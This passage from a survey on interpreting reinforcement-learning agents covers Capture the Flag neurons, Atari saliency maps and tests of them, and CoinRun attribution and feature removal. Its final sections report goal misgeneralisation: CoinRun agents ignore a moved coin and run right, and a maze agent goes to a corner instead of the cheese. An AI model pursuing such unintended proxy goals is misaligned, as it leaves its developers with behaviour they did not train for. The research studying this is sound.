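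After about 45,000 training games, the fact that the teammate neuron encodes could already be read from the hidden state, but only by combining many units. By about 200,000 games, that neuron alone was enough. Nobody trained the agent to report this fact, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can produce a single-neuron representation without explicit training to do so.

Strong clues in the agent's input make this easier to explain. The screen displays the status of the flags. The network also receives its previous reward, and there is a separate reward for each of 13 events, including a teammate picking up the flag and the opponents picking up the flag. A neuron could switch on when one of these rewards arrives and stay on until another event ends the situation. This would still require memory, but the agent wouldn't need to see a teammate or reason about where the flag must be.

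A saliency map gives some evidence that a flag neuron uses the status display. Jaderberg and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel affected a neuron that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag. In the one example they chose, which may not be typical, the neuron was most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag, then two steps later to both opponents. Two steps after that, once the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, it was most sensitive to the information displayed on screen.

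### A map of hidden states

Probes test for facts that a researcher has thought of in advance. To look at the hidden state as a whole, Jaderberg and colleagues used t-SNE, an algorithm that plots each moment of play as a dot on a plane and places moments with similar activations close together. The algorithm uses no facts about the game. The researchers then coloured each dot by the situation at that moment, combining the status of the flags, the type of room and whether the agent was waiting to return after being tagged. Dots of the same colour formed clusters.

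Other researchers had drawn similar maps for Atari agents. The clusters show that the network's activations are alike in situations that a human player would group together, but this may be because the images are alike too. On the indoor game maps, the bases are red and blue, corridors are yellow and empty rooms are grey, so even a simple summary of the pixels would group moments by room. Clustering by flag status is harder to explain this way, since flag status takes up only a small part of the image. The baseline agent received the same kind of images, but its activation map was noticeably less organised, especially by who held the flags, which is some evidence that similar images don't fully explain the clusters. A map of an untrained network's activations would be a more direct control.

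t-SNE mainly preserves which dots are near neighbours, so the distance between two separate clusters on the map is a poor measure of how differently the network represents those situations.

### Does the play depend on these neurons?

AlphaStar's activation panel shows that activations changed at certain moments in one game. The Capture the Flag study links particular activations to facts about the game, and these links can be tested on new games. If the teammate neuron stayed inactive while the teammate carried the flag, for example, its label would be wrong. DeepMind could have tested AlphaStar's activations the same way, by using the replays to label each moment with facts such as the size of MaNa's army.

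But these measurements don't show that an FTW agent would play differently without its flag neurons. The hidden state feeds the policy, the value head and extra outputs used in training. When a teammate has the flag, a reward for scoring may be only seconds away, so a neuron that tracks this would improve the value estimate. It could have developed for that purpose and have almost no effect on the agent's actions. OpenAI Five's decoders likewise don't show that the information they read guides the play.

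Jaderberg and colleagues report no experiment that changed these neurons. Researchers could hold the teammate neuron at its usual level for "not carrying the flag" while the teammate was carrying it, and record the value estimate and the agent's actions. If neither changed, the agent might still use the information that its teammate had the flag, because other units could carry that information, as they did before the single neuron formed. Researchers would then have to remove the information from the whole hidden state, for instance by changing activations along the direction that the linear probe uses, and check that no new probe could recover it.

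## Atari agents: value curves, saliency maps and a test of what they explain

Games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, are simple enough that a researcher can move one object on the screen and check whether an explanation of an agent's play still holds. Researchers displayed value estimates, activations and maps of which parts of the screen supposedly influenced the agents' play for several years before they ran that check.

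### A value estimate measured in points

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN). It receives the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and has one output for each possible action. The output Q(s, a) estimates the reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can from then on. Apart from occasional random moves, the agent takes the action with the highest output. The highest output is also the value estimate for the state.

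Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), applied the method to 49 games. The forecast is a discounted sum of future rewards:

r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + 0.99² r₃ + …

The agent acts 15 times a second, so distant rewards fade as quickly as they do for the Capture the Flag agents. Training counted any gain in score as 1 and any loss as −1, so a target worth 200 points adds no more to the estimate than one worth 10. In games with several lives, losing a life ended the training episode, so the estimate covers only the rewards expected before the next lost life.

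As with OpenAI Five, this value estimate can't be converted to a chance of winning. In *Pong*, an electronic table tennis game, an agent trailing by 20 points can have almost the same value estimate as one leading by 20, because the estimate mostly reflects who will win the next point.

In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. The 2013 paper plots the value estimate over 30 frames. The estimate jumps when an enemy appears on the left of the screen (point A), before the agent has scored anything. The agent fires a torpedo, and the estimate peaks as the torpedo is about to hit (point B). After the enemy disappears, the estimate falls back to roughly where it started (point C).

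The estimate fell because it counts only future rewards, and the agent had already collected the reward for the hit. If the estimate after the hit is 4, the estimate just before it should be 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. Someone reading the curve as a chance of winning would wrongly conclude that the hit had hurt the agent.

In *Breakout*, the value estimate reflects rewards further in the future. The player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. If the ball gets through a tunnel in the wall, it bounces around above the bricks and clears many of them without further help. While the agent is clearing the lowest row, its value estimate is about 17, roughly what it would earn by breaking a brick every 0.4 seconds forever. The estimate rises to about 21 when the ball is about to break through, and passes 23 once it has. The rise before the breakthrough shows that the network associates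 a nearly finished tunnel with a burst of reward, but not that the agent dug the tunnel to get that reward.

The separate action values also show when the choice of action becomes critical. At one moment in *Pong*, the ball is approaching the agent's paddle and every action has a value of about 0.7, so the choice hardly matters yet. Slightly later, the value of "up" is still high, but "down" has fallen to −0.9 because moving down would now miss the ball. The state's value alone would not show this change, because it stays high.

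Each of these curves covers too short a stretch of play to judge accuracy. The equivalent of a calibration test would add up the discounted rewards that followed each frame, over many games, and compare the totals with the forecasts.

### A map of screens coloured by value

Mnih and colleagues also let the agent play *Space Invaders* for two hours and recorded the 512 activations of its last hidden layer. They used t-SNE to map each screen to a dot, as Jaderberg and colleagues later did for Capture the Flag, and coloured the dots by the agent's value estimates.

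The estimates were high for screens full of enemy ships and for screens with almost none left, but lower for half-cleared screens. The paper's explanation is that clearing a screen brings up another full of ships, so an almost empty screen will soon be followed by plenty of reward. If the network had simply learned to count the remaining ships, the almost empty screens would have had the lowest values.

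The similar colours of neighbouring dots prove little by themselves, because the outputs are weighted sums of those 512 activations. Screens with nearly identical activations must therefore have nearly identical values, even in an untrained network. More interestingly, some screens that look different ended up close together. They differed in the orange bunkers that shelter the player, which Mnih and colleagues say matter little near the end of a level. This is plausible, and one could test it by deleting the bunkers from a screen and checking whether the value changes.

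### Blurring a patch of the screen

The colours on such a map show how the network rates a screen, but not which part of the screen the rating depends on. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) uses a perturbation saliency map to study this dependence. The paper's agents have a policy and a critic, which share several convolutional layers and an LSTM.

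To measure the importance of a location, they blur the current frame around it and run the network again. The altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen location and fades towards 0 further away. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The saliency of the location for the policy and for the value estimate is then

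S_policy = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

S_value = ½ (V − V′)²

Here uₐ is the raw score for action a, which the network's final step turns into a probability, and primes mark values from the blurred frame. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because a solid square would add edges and colours that the network might react to. They repeated the procedure at 256 locations, every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame, and drew the policy's saliency in blue and the critic's in red.

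Suppose a *Pong* agent has scores of 2, 0.5 and −1 for up, stay and down, and a value estimate of 0.7. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0 and the value to 0.4. The probability of moving up falls from 79% to 51%, and the saliencies are

S_policy = ½ (1² + 0² + 1²) = 1

S_value = ½ × 0.3² = 0.045

If blurring another patch raises all three scores by 1, the policy saliency is ½ (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, higher than for the ball, but the three probabilities don't change. The formula can therefore mark a region as important even when it has no effect on the choice. Squaring also removes the sign, so a bright red patch may raise or lower the value estimate.

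### Agents that relied on the wrong cue

The best evidence for the method comes from agents trained with a misleading cue that the researchers had planted. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to encode the action a strong agent would most likely take, then trained new agents to copy that agent's policy. They trained control agents the same way but with random hints. Both kinds reached human scores or better in *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and showed that the overfitted agents, those trained with real hints, were highly sensitive to the hint pixels. But a small, isolated cue in a known place is probably about the easiest thing to find with such a map.

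The maps also suggested faults in agents that played badly:

- In *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts, several partly trained agents seemed to track the cleared corridors. The maps showed little sensitivity to the ghosts or to Pac-Man.
- In *Frostbite*, the agent should have been tracking the ice platform it was about to jump to, but the bright area was the goal at the top of the screen.
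- In *Enduro*, a racing game, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of the car ahead.

The first finding, from a saliency map, led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero. To find out whether this caused the neglect of the ghosts, they would have had to add a penalty and retrain the agent.

Greydanus and colleagues' interpretation of the strong *Pong* agent is less secure. The agent often won points with a shot the built-in opponent could not return. While it lined up this shot, the saliency map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that works against this predictable opponent. But the blur affects only the current frame, and the LSTM still holds information from earlier ones. An agent that had worked out the ball's path from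 those earlier frames would also barely react to a blurred ball. Changing the opponent's behaviour would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

### Testing the explanations by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, asked how often researchers ran such tests. In a set of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, all in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. For all 46 claims, the researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus. For 40, they also offered an explanation of the behaviour, but they gave further evidence for only three.

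Two of those three show how simple a test can be. Saliency maps had suggested that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent was memorising positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside its usual route. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated the moves from training. Another agent shot at *Space Invaders* ships from the left, which suited their triangular formation. It kept doing so, without success, when the formation was inverted.

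Other claims were hard to test, such as that a *Seaquest* agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, or that an *Enduro* agent "celebrates in advance" of reaching its target. To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern in which researchers state which object is salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results.

They then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the game's state. Blurring produces an image that could never appear in the game, whereas Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games, lets a researcher move the bricks or enemies and then draws the new frame by the normal rules. If the network represents a tunnel in *Breakout* as a tunnel, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be about as salient.

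They ran the tests on newly trained agents, using saliency maps made with three methods. One was the blurring method. Jacobian saliency estimates the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, and object saliency covers whole objects with the background colour.

In *Breakout*, the hypothesis was that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims the ball at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when moved left and more salient when moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern, nor did mirroring the whole scene. So the saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

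This refutes the idea that the map showed the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the place where it usually makes them, but the experiment couldn't test this because it measured saliency and not where the ball went.

In *Amidar*, the player travels along every passage of a grid while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the agent uses the score to guide its route, which could work because the game is deterministic. They changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, and making it count down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps.

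Every change lowered the total reward, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, so each accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in the other. The text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but the appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, because the agent played very differently even when the maps were similar.

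The result also supports the maps, however, because they correctly identified the score as a cue that affected play. Few people would have guessed this from watching the agent. The maps did not show how the agent used the score or how badly it would play when the score was wrong.

In *Amidar*, enemies seemed to light up on the saliency maps when they came close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, object saliency had no consistent relationship with distance. With the blurring method, saliency tended to be higher when enemies were closer, but the correlations with distance were weak, between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13. Most of the weak relationship therefore probably came from something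 else that changes as enemies approach during normal play.

Agents may of course avoid enemies whose saliency doesn't vary with distance. What failed was the inference from the map.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues call saliency maps an exploratory tool, meaning that the maps can suggest what to test but can't replace the test. They don't recommend giving the maps up. The *Ms. Pac-Man* rewards, the extra pellet and the *Amidar* score support this role, because each time a map drew attention to something researchers might otherwise have overlooked, and a check of the game or an experiment then settled at least part of the question. Since people see patterns that aren't there, as with the nearby enemies, the check should use new situations rather than the frames that suggested the idea.

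A saliency map can only suggest good hypotheses if it reflects what the network computes. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on DQN agents for four games. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output, which should change a faithful map a great deal. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little when the output layer became random, even though this layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the method's formula, which adds up changes in the outputs for all actions. When they counted only the chosen action's output, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

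Next they covered the whole frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If the map is right, the network's output for its original choice should recover quickly, which gives a high score. No method did consistently well. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, maps made by blacking out squares scored 3.08 for the value estimate with a black covering, while random maps scored 0.53. With a covering of random noise, the blacking-out maps scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. A map of the network's sensitivity to one kind of disturbance may therefore be a poor guide to its sensitivity to another.

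The best method also depended on what was being explained. Blacking out squares worked best for the value of the state, while SARFA, which focuses on changes specific to the chosen action, worked best for the advantage, which is how much higher an action's value is than the state's. The SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined never highlighted the game's score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. Both kinds of map can be right, because the score may help to predict future reward without favouring any particular move.

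*Action Q-Transformer* (2023) builds this distinction into the network, with separate attention maps for the value of the state and the advantage of each action. (Attention here means the weights that the network itself gives to parts of the image.) In *Seaquest*, the value map highlighted the oxygen gauge only in frames where the submarine was running out. The paper infers that the agent recognises the need for more oxygen. That may be true, but Atrey and colleagues had criticised this type of inference. An earlier *Seaquest* agent in their survey mostly died of suffocation, which its developers discovered by running it. A direct test would be to lower the gauge in the game's state and count how often the submarine surfaces.

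Other researchers have made the maps more quantitative. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how the distribution of saliency changes during training, using a method that passes relevance backwards through the network's layers. It also describes a 2021 study in which agents' saliency maps came to resemble where human players look as the agents' scores improved. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that such comparisons can help explain an agent's failures. They could well flag an agent that depends on the score display. But an agent can focus on the same places as a person without using the information in the same way, and a misleading map could resemble human gaze by chance.

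All these evaluations are difficult because nobody knows the true reasons for a trained network's choices. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes checking explanation methods on a simulated Atari console whose workings are completely known. A method that gives wrong answers there would deserve little trust elsewhere, but right answers would be weaker evidence that it works on trained networks, which may be organised very differently from a console.

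### Do the displays help people?

A display might still help people understand an agent even if it describes the network imperfectly. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a *Breakout* agent that used the hint pixels and one that didn't. Without saliency maps, 11 students correctly picked the second agent as more robust. With the maps, 18 did. The students all watched the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from a second viewing, but many mentioned the highlighted hint pixels.

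*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) compared object saliency maps with plain screenshots as aids to predicting a Pac-Man agent's next move and found them equally helpful. Performance differed a lot between situations, so the maps may be useful in some and misleading in others.

In a larger experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people with no training in AI. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Each time, they predicted which object it would attack, then watched what it did. One group saw no explanation, another saw saliency maps, a third saw "reward bars", and the last saw both. The bars divide the value of an action into six types of expected reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones:

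Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Afterwards, the participants described how the agent worked. Those who had seen both the reward bars and the saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Taken separately, the evidence of a benefit was fairly good for the bars (p = 0.012) and weaker for the maps (p = 0.086). Participants' predictions of the agent's moves varied widely between decisions, and no group clearly improved during the session.

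Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed a fault in the agent's value estimates. The estimates predicted heavy losses from damaging the agent's own side, even for many actions that attacked enemies. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training, in which the agent learned the value of its behaviour while it was still trying random actions, including attacks on friendly units. The trained agent appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no alternative, but its estimates still included the losses from those mistakes. A saliency map could not have shown the direction of this error, and the error would not have been visible in a single combined value estimate.

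## CoinRun: tracing the value estimate to objects on the screen

Most of the saliency maps for Atari agents mark parts of the screen without showing whether each part raises or lowers the value estimate. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game in which it has to reach a coin. They divided the agent's value estimate among the objects in view, giving each object a positive or negative contribution. They then edited the network so that the agent could no longer see some of those objects properly. Other researchers later moved the coin and found that similar agents ran past it.

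### The game and the agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun as a test of how well agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right, avoiding enemies and other hazards that kill it on contact. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, so developers can train an agent on as many different levels as they like.

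Hilton and colleagues' network receives a 64 × 64 colour image with the character at the centre. The network has no memory, so two small squares in the top left corner of the image encode the character's horizontal and vertical speed. It outputs a value estimate and a probability for each of nine actions. It trained for about 2 billion time steps.

The value head serves only as a critic. Its estimate is close to a win probability because the coin is the only reward. The estimate is the chance of getting the coin, multiplied by 0.999 for each time step until then. A coin the agent is certain to reach in 50 steps gives 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95, so an estimate of 95% doesn't necessarily mean the agent will fail one time in twenty.

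### Dividing the value estimate among features

The researchers chose to study the third of the network's five convolutional layers because its 32 channels respond to recognisable objects. The other layers were much harder to interpret. They had designed the network with this in mind, using five convolutional layers instead of the standard twelve, which concentrated the object channels in one layer.

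Let A(x) be that layer's activations for a screen x, and let F be the rest of the network, from that layer to the value estimate. Then V(x) = F(A(x)). A simple way to attribute V is to multiply each activation by the slope of F at that point, which is the rate at which the estimate changes with that activation. This can be badly wrong where F has levelled off. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.3 as a coin channel goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. If the channel's activation is 2, the slope is zero, so this method attributes none of the estimate to the coin.

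Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope over the whole way from zero to the actual activations:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here ∇F lists the slope for every activation, α scales all the activations up from 0 to their actual size, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In the example, the slope is 0.3 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.15, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the coin its full 0.3. The researchers approximated the integral with ten values of α.

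The attributions always add up to V(x) − F(0), where F(0) is the estimate with the whole layer set to zero. If F(0) is 0.90 and V(x) is 0.95, the coin might contribute +0.07, an enemy −0.04 and everything else +0.02. These contributions depend on the starting point, which here is the all-zero layer. Zero worked well in practice, since F(0) was similar in size to the average value estimate, but a real screen probably never produces an all-zero layer.

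This gives a separate attribution for each of the 32 channels at every position on the screen, which is too much to look at. Non-negative matrix factorisation reduces the channels to a few features. It starts from a table M that has a row for each position in a few thousand screens and a column for each channel, and looks for two smaller tables such that

M ≈ WH

with no negative numbers in W or H. Each row of H describes one feature as a mixture of channels, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. Because nothing is negative, features can add together but never cancel. Attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues put their positive and negative parts into separate rows. They could have factorised the activations instead, but attributions favour channels that both respond to something and affect the value estimate. Most of the resulting features consisted almost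 entirely of a single channel.

Finally, each feature gets a colour. One picture shows where the features raise the estimate and another where they lower it, with larger circles for larger attributions. To name a feature, the researchers looked at the patches of screen where it responded most strongly. These names can be incomplete, since the feature they called "coin" also responds strongly to the speed square in the corner when the character is running right at full speed.

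### What raised and lowered the estimate

Coins usually raised the value estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it. On one example screen, the ten largest contributions, each from one feature at one position, made up more than 80% of the total attribution.

On the same screen, though, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. The researchers' best guess was that this happens when things tend to appear together. For example, every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. All three would give the same forecasts on ordinary levels.

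To find mistakes, the researchers searched for steps where events turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had predicted. In two cases they traced a sudden change in the estimate to misread scenery:

- The estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature.
- The estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The character was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, and the buzzsaw feature responded to it.

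Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's play. The attribution pictures make both explanations plausible, and repainting the shape or the background would be an easy way to confirm them.

The agent's actual losses, around 1 in 200 levels, had other causes. Hilton and colleagues analysed a few and found that they often resulted from the agent's lack of memory, sometimes combined with an unlucky random choice of action. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the platform the character was going to land on dropped out of view. In a third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

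### Making the agent blind to a hazard

Hilton and colleagues then tested two of the features by removing them. If h is the list of 32 activations at one position and v is the feature's mixture of channels, the edit replaces h with

h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

This subtracts the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers built the subtraction into the weights of the next layer, so it applied to every screen. Because each feature was nearly a single channel, the edit was almost the same as cutting that channel's connections to the next layer.

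They removed the buzzsaw feature from one copy of the network and the left-moving enemy feature from another. Each version played 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels lost to each cause, and includes a run in which the original network played with invisible buzzsaws.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
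| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and had no clear effect on other deaths. Removing the other feature made deaths from left-moving enemies about 29 times as common. The number of levels in which a right-moving enemy killed the agent also rose, from 12 to 97. Enemies can turn round, so an agent that hasn't detected one approaching may still collide with it after it turns.

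The result of the edit is much stronger evidence than the attribution picture. People chose the name "buzzsaw" by looking at examples, and the picture could look convincing even if the name were wrong. The edit tested the prediction that the agent would start hitting buzzsaws but otherwise play as before, which could have failed. If the edit had damaged the network more generally, all kinds of death would have increased.

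The edit also provides evidence about the policy. The attributions covered only the value estimate, but the edited layer feeds both the value head and the policy, and the deaths show that the policy also depends on the buzzsaw feature.

Removing the feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It raised deaths by buzzsaw by 12.39 percentage points, which is 39% of the 31.83-point increase caused by making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this share to around 50% before the agent's other abilities began to suffer, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. An attribution picture can therefore show a feature that matters and still miss much of how the network recognises the object.

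Both edits removed hazards. The researchers do not report removing the coin feature, which would have tested whether the agent needs to see the coin.

### Do varied levels make features easier to interpret?

The researchers found interpretable features only when the agent had trained on many different levels. This led them to propose a "diversity hypothesis", that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations are varied enough. The variety has to be in what the features represent. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but has only a few visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the interpretable features were in the layer that locates objects.

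They reasoned that a network trained on few levels can memorise them, so it doesn't need features that work on other levels. A network trained on 100 levels showed this. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as though it had memorised the number of steps left, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects.

To measure the effect, they trained two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers independently judged how many of each network's eight features were interpretable. The table shows the average results.

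| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All of the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so good play on those levels is weak evidence that a network's features will make sense to a person.

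The trend is large, but the judgements were noisy. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher's score was 52.5% and the other's was 8.75%. The researchers also weren't fully blind to the number of levels, since they could recognise a network that had memorised its levels by its smooth value curve. They stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

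One of their own experiments fits it less well. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate a chosen channel, a method that works on networks trained to recognise photographs, but got only clouds of colour. Retraining on a version of the game with more varied, randomly generated graphics didn't help. They suggest that simple visual shortcuts were still enough to win, so variety may help only if the task forces the network to deal with it.

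Later work has come close to the hypothesis without settling it. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares attribution maps for five CoinRun agents and finds more diffuse maps in a weaker one, but it compares types of agent rather than amounts of training variety. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result about the middle step of the argument, from varied levels to features that work elsewhere:

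performance gap ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) × I(Z; L) )

The gap is the difference in expected reward between the training levels and all possible levels. |L| is the number of training levels, D is the range of possible values, and I(Z; L) measures how much the policy's features reveal about which training level the agent is on. More levels, or features that identify the level less well, guarantee a smaller gap. But a feature could work on every level and still make no sense to a person, so this result doesn't establish the link to interpretability.

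### When the coin moves

The layout varies a great deal across the 100,000 training levels, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent that heads for the coin therefore gets the same reward in training as one that simply heads right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

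Counting collected coins would have been a poor way to discover this, because a coin often lies on the route to the end. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the first figure could be mistaken for that of an agent that tries to get the coin and often fails. The study found that the standard agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. Langosco and colleagues estimated their own base rate by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this rate predicted, so the coin may have influenced their play somewhat.

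Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find them in the rest of it.

The network whose buzzsaw feature could be removed also runs past the coin when it has been moved, even though one of its features clearly responds to coins and usually raises the value estimate. A network can therefore have an interpretable coin feature without a policy of going to coins. The test levels also lacked the speed squares this network had trained with, so the coin's position was not the only change from training.

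### What the critic had learned

The coin might still have raised the value estimate even though the policy ignored it. To check, Langosco and colleagues averaged the value estimate over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

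This seems to contradict the earlier attribution pictures, in which coins raised the estimate. The two studies used different networks and slightly different versions of the game, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But the pictures came from ordinary levels, where the coin and the wall always appear together, so the credit can be split between them in many ways. Showing the critic the end of a level without a coin removes that ambiguity. Moving the bricks in *Breakout* likewise tested an idea that the map alone couldn't confirm.

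Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, based on how steeply the value estimate changes with each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The signs of the attributions were hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, so the researchers looked only at their size. They concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but they couldn't rule out from the maps alone that the coin mattered somewhat.

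The results so far could mean that the policy and the critic learned the same wrong goal of reaching the wall. To distinguish "go to the wall" from "go right", Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical run, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. But the agent carried on to the right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. An agent trying to reach the state with the highest value would have stayed just left of the wall, or come back after passing through.

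The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, with the policy moving right and the critic forecasting reward at the wall. The value estimate peaked at the wall, but the agent's actions show that it wasn't trying to get there. A high value estimate from a critic like this one doesn't necessarily show what the policy is pursuing. Inferring a goal from a high estimate would be reasonable for TD-Gammon, which uses its forecasts to choose moves.

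The estimate was also wrong as a forecast, because an agent that runs past the coin to the wall gets no reward there. On ordinary levels the same forecast would have been right, so checking the critic's calibration on those levels could not have revealed the error.

### Why the two can come apart

The policy chooses actions and the value head forecasts reward, so they need different information. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent can choose well if it knows only whether the current part is defective, but to forecast its total reward it also has to know how many parts are left. In CoinRun, "move right and avoid hazards" works without knowing how far away the end is, but a good forecast depends on the distance, because the agent may die on the way and later rewards are discounted.

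Garcin and colleagues gave the policy and the critic separate networks on the set of games that includes CoinRun, and the two specialised. Compared with a shared network's features, the policy's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was on, and the critic's contained 35% more. Information linking one moment to the next fell by 96% in the policy's features and rose by 324% in the critic's. Both contained more information about future reward than the shared features, by 37% for the policy and 41% for the critic.

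The policy and critic in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents shared all their convolutional layers but were still inconsistent with each other, so sharing features doesn't guarantee that the two outputs will use them in the same way. The critic does affect what the policy learns, though. Garcin and colleagues found that even a fully separate critic influences how the agent explores and which experiences it learns from.

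To find out what a policy pursues, researchers therefore have to study the policy itself. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied another agent from Langosco and colleagues' work, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. Editing a single channel in the network partly redirected the mouse, which is direct evidence that the channel helps determine where it goes.

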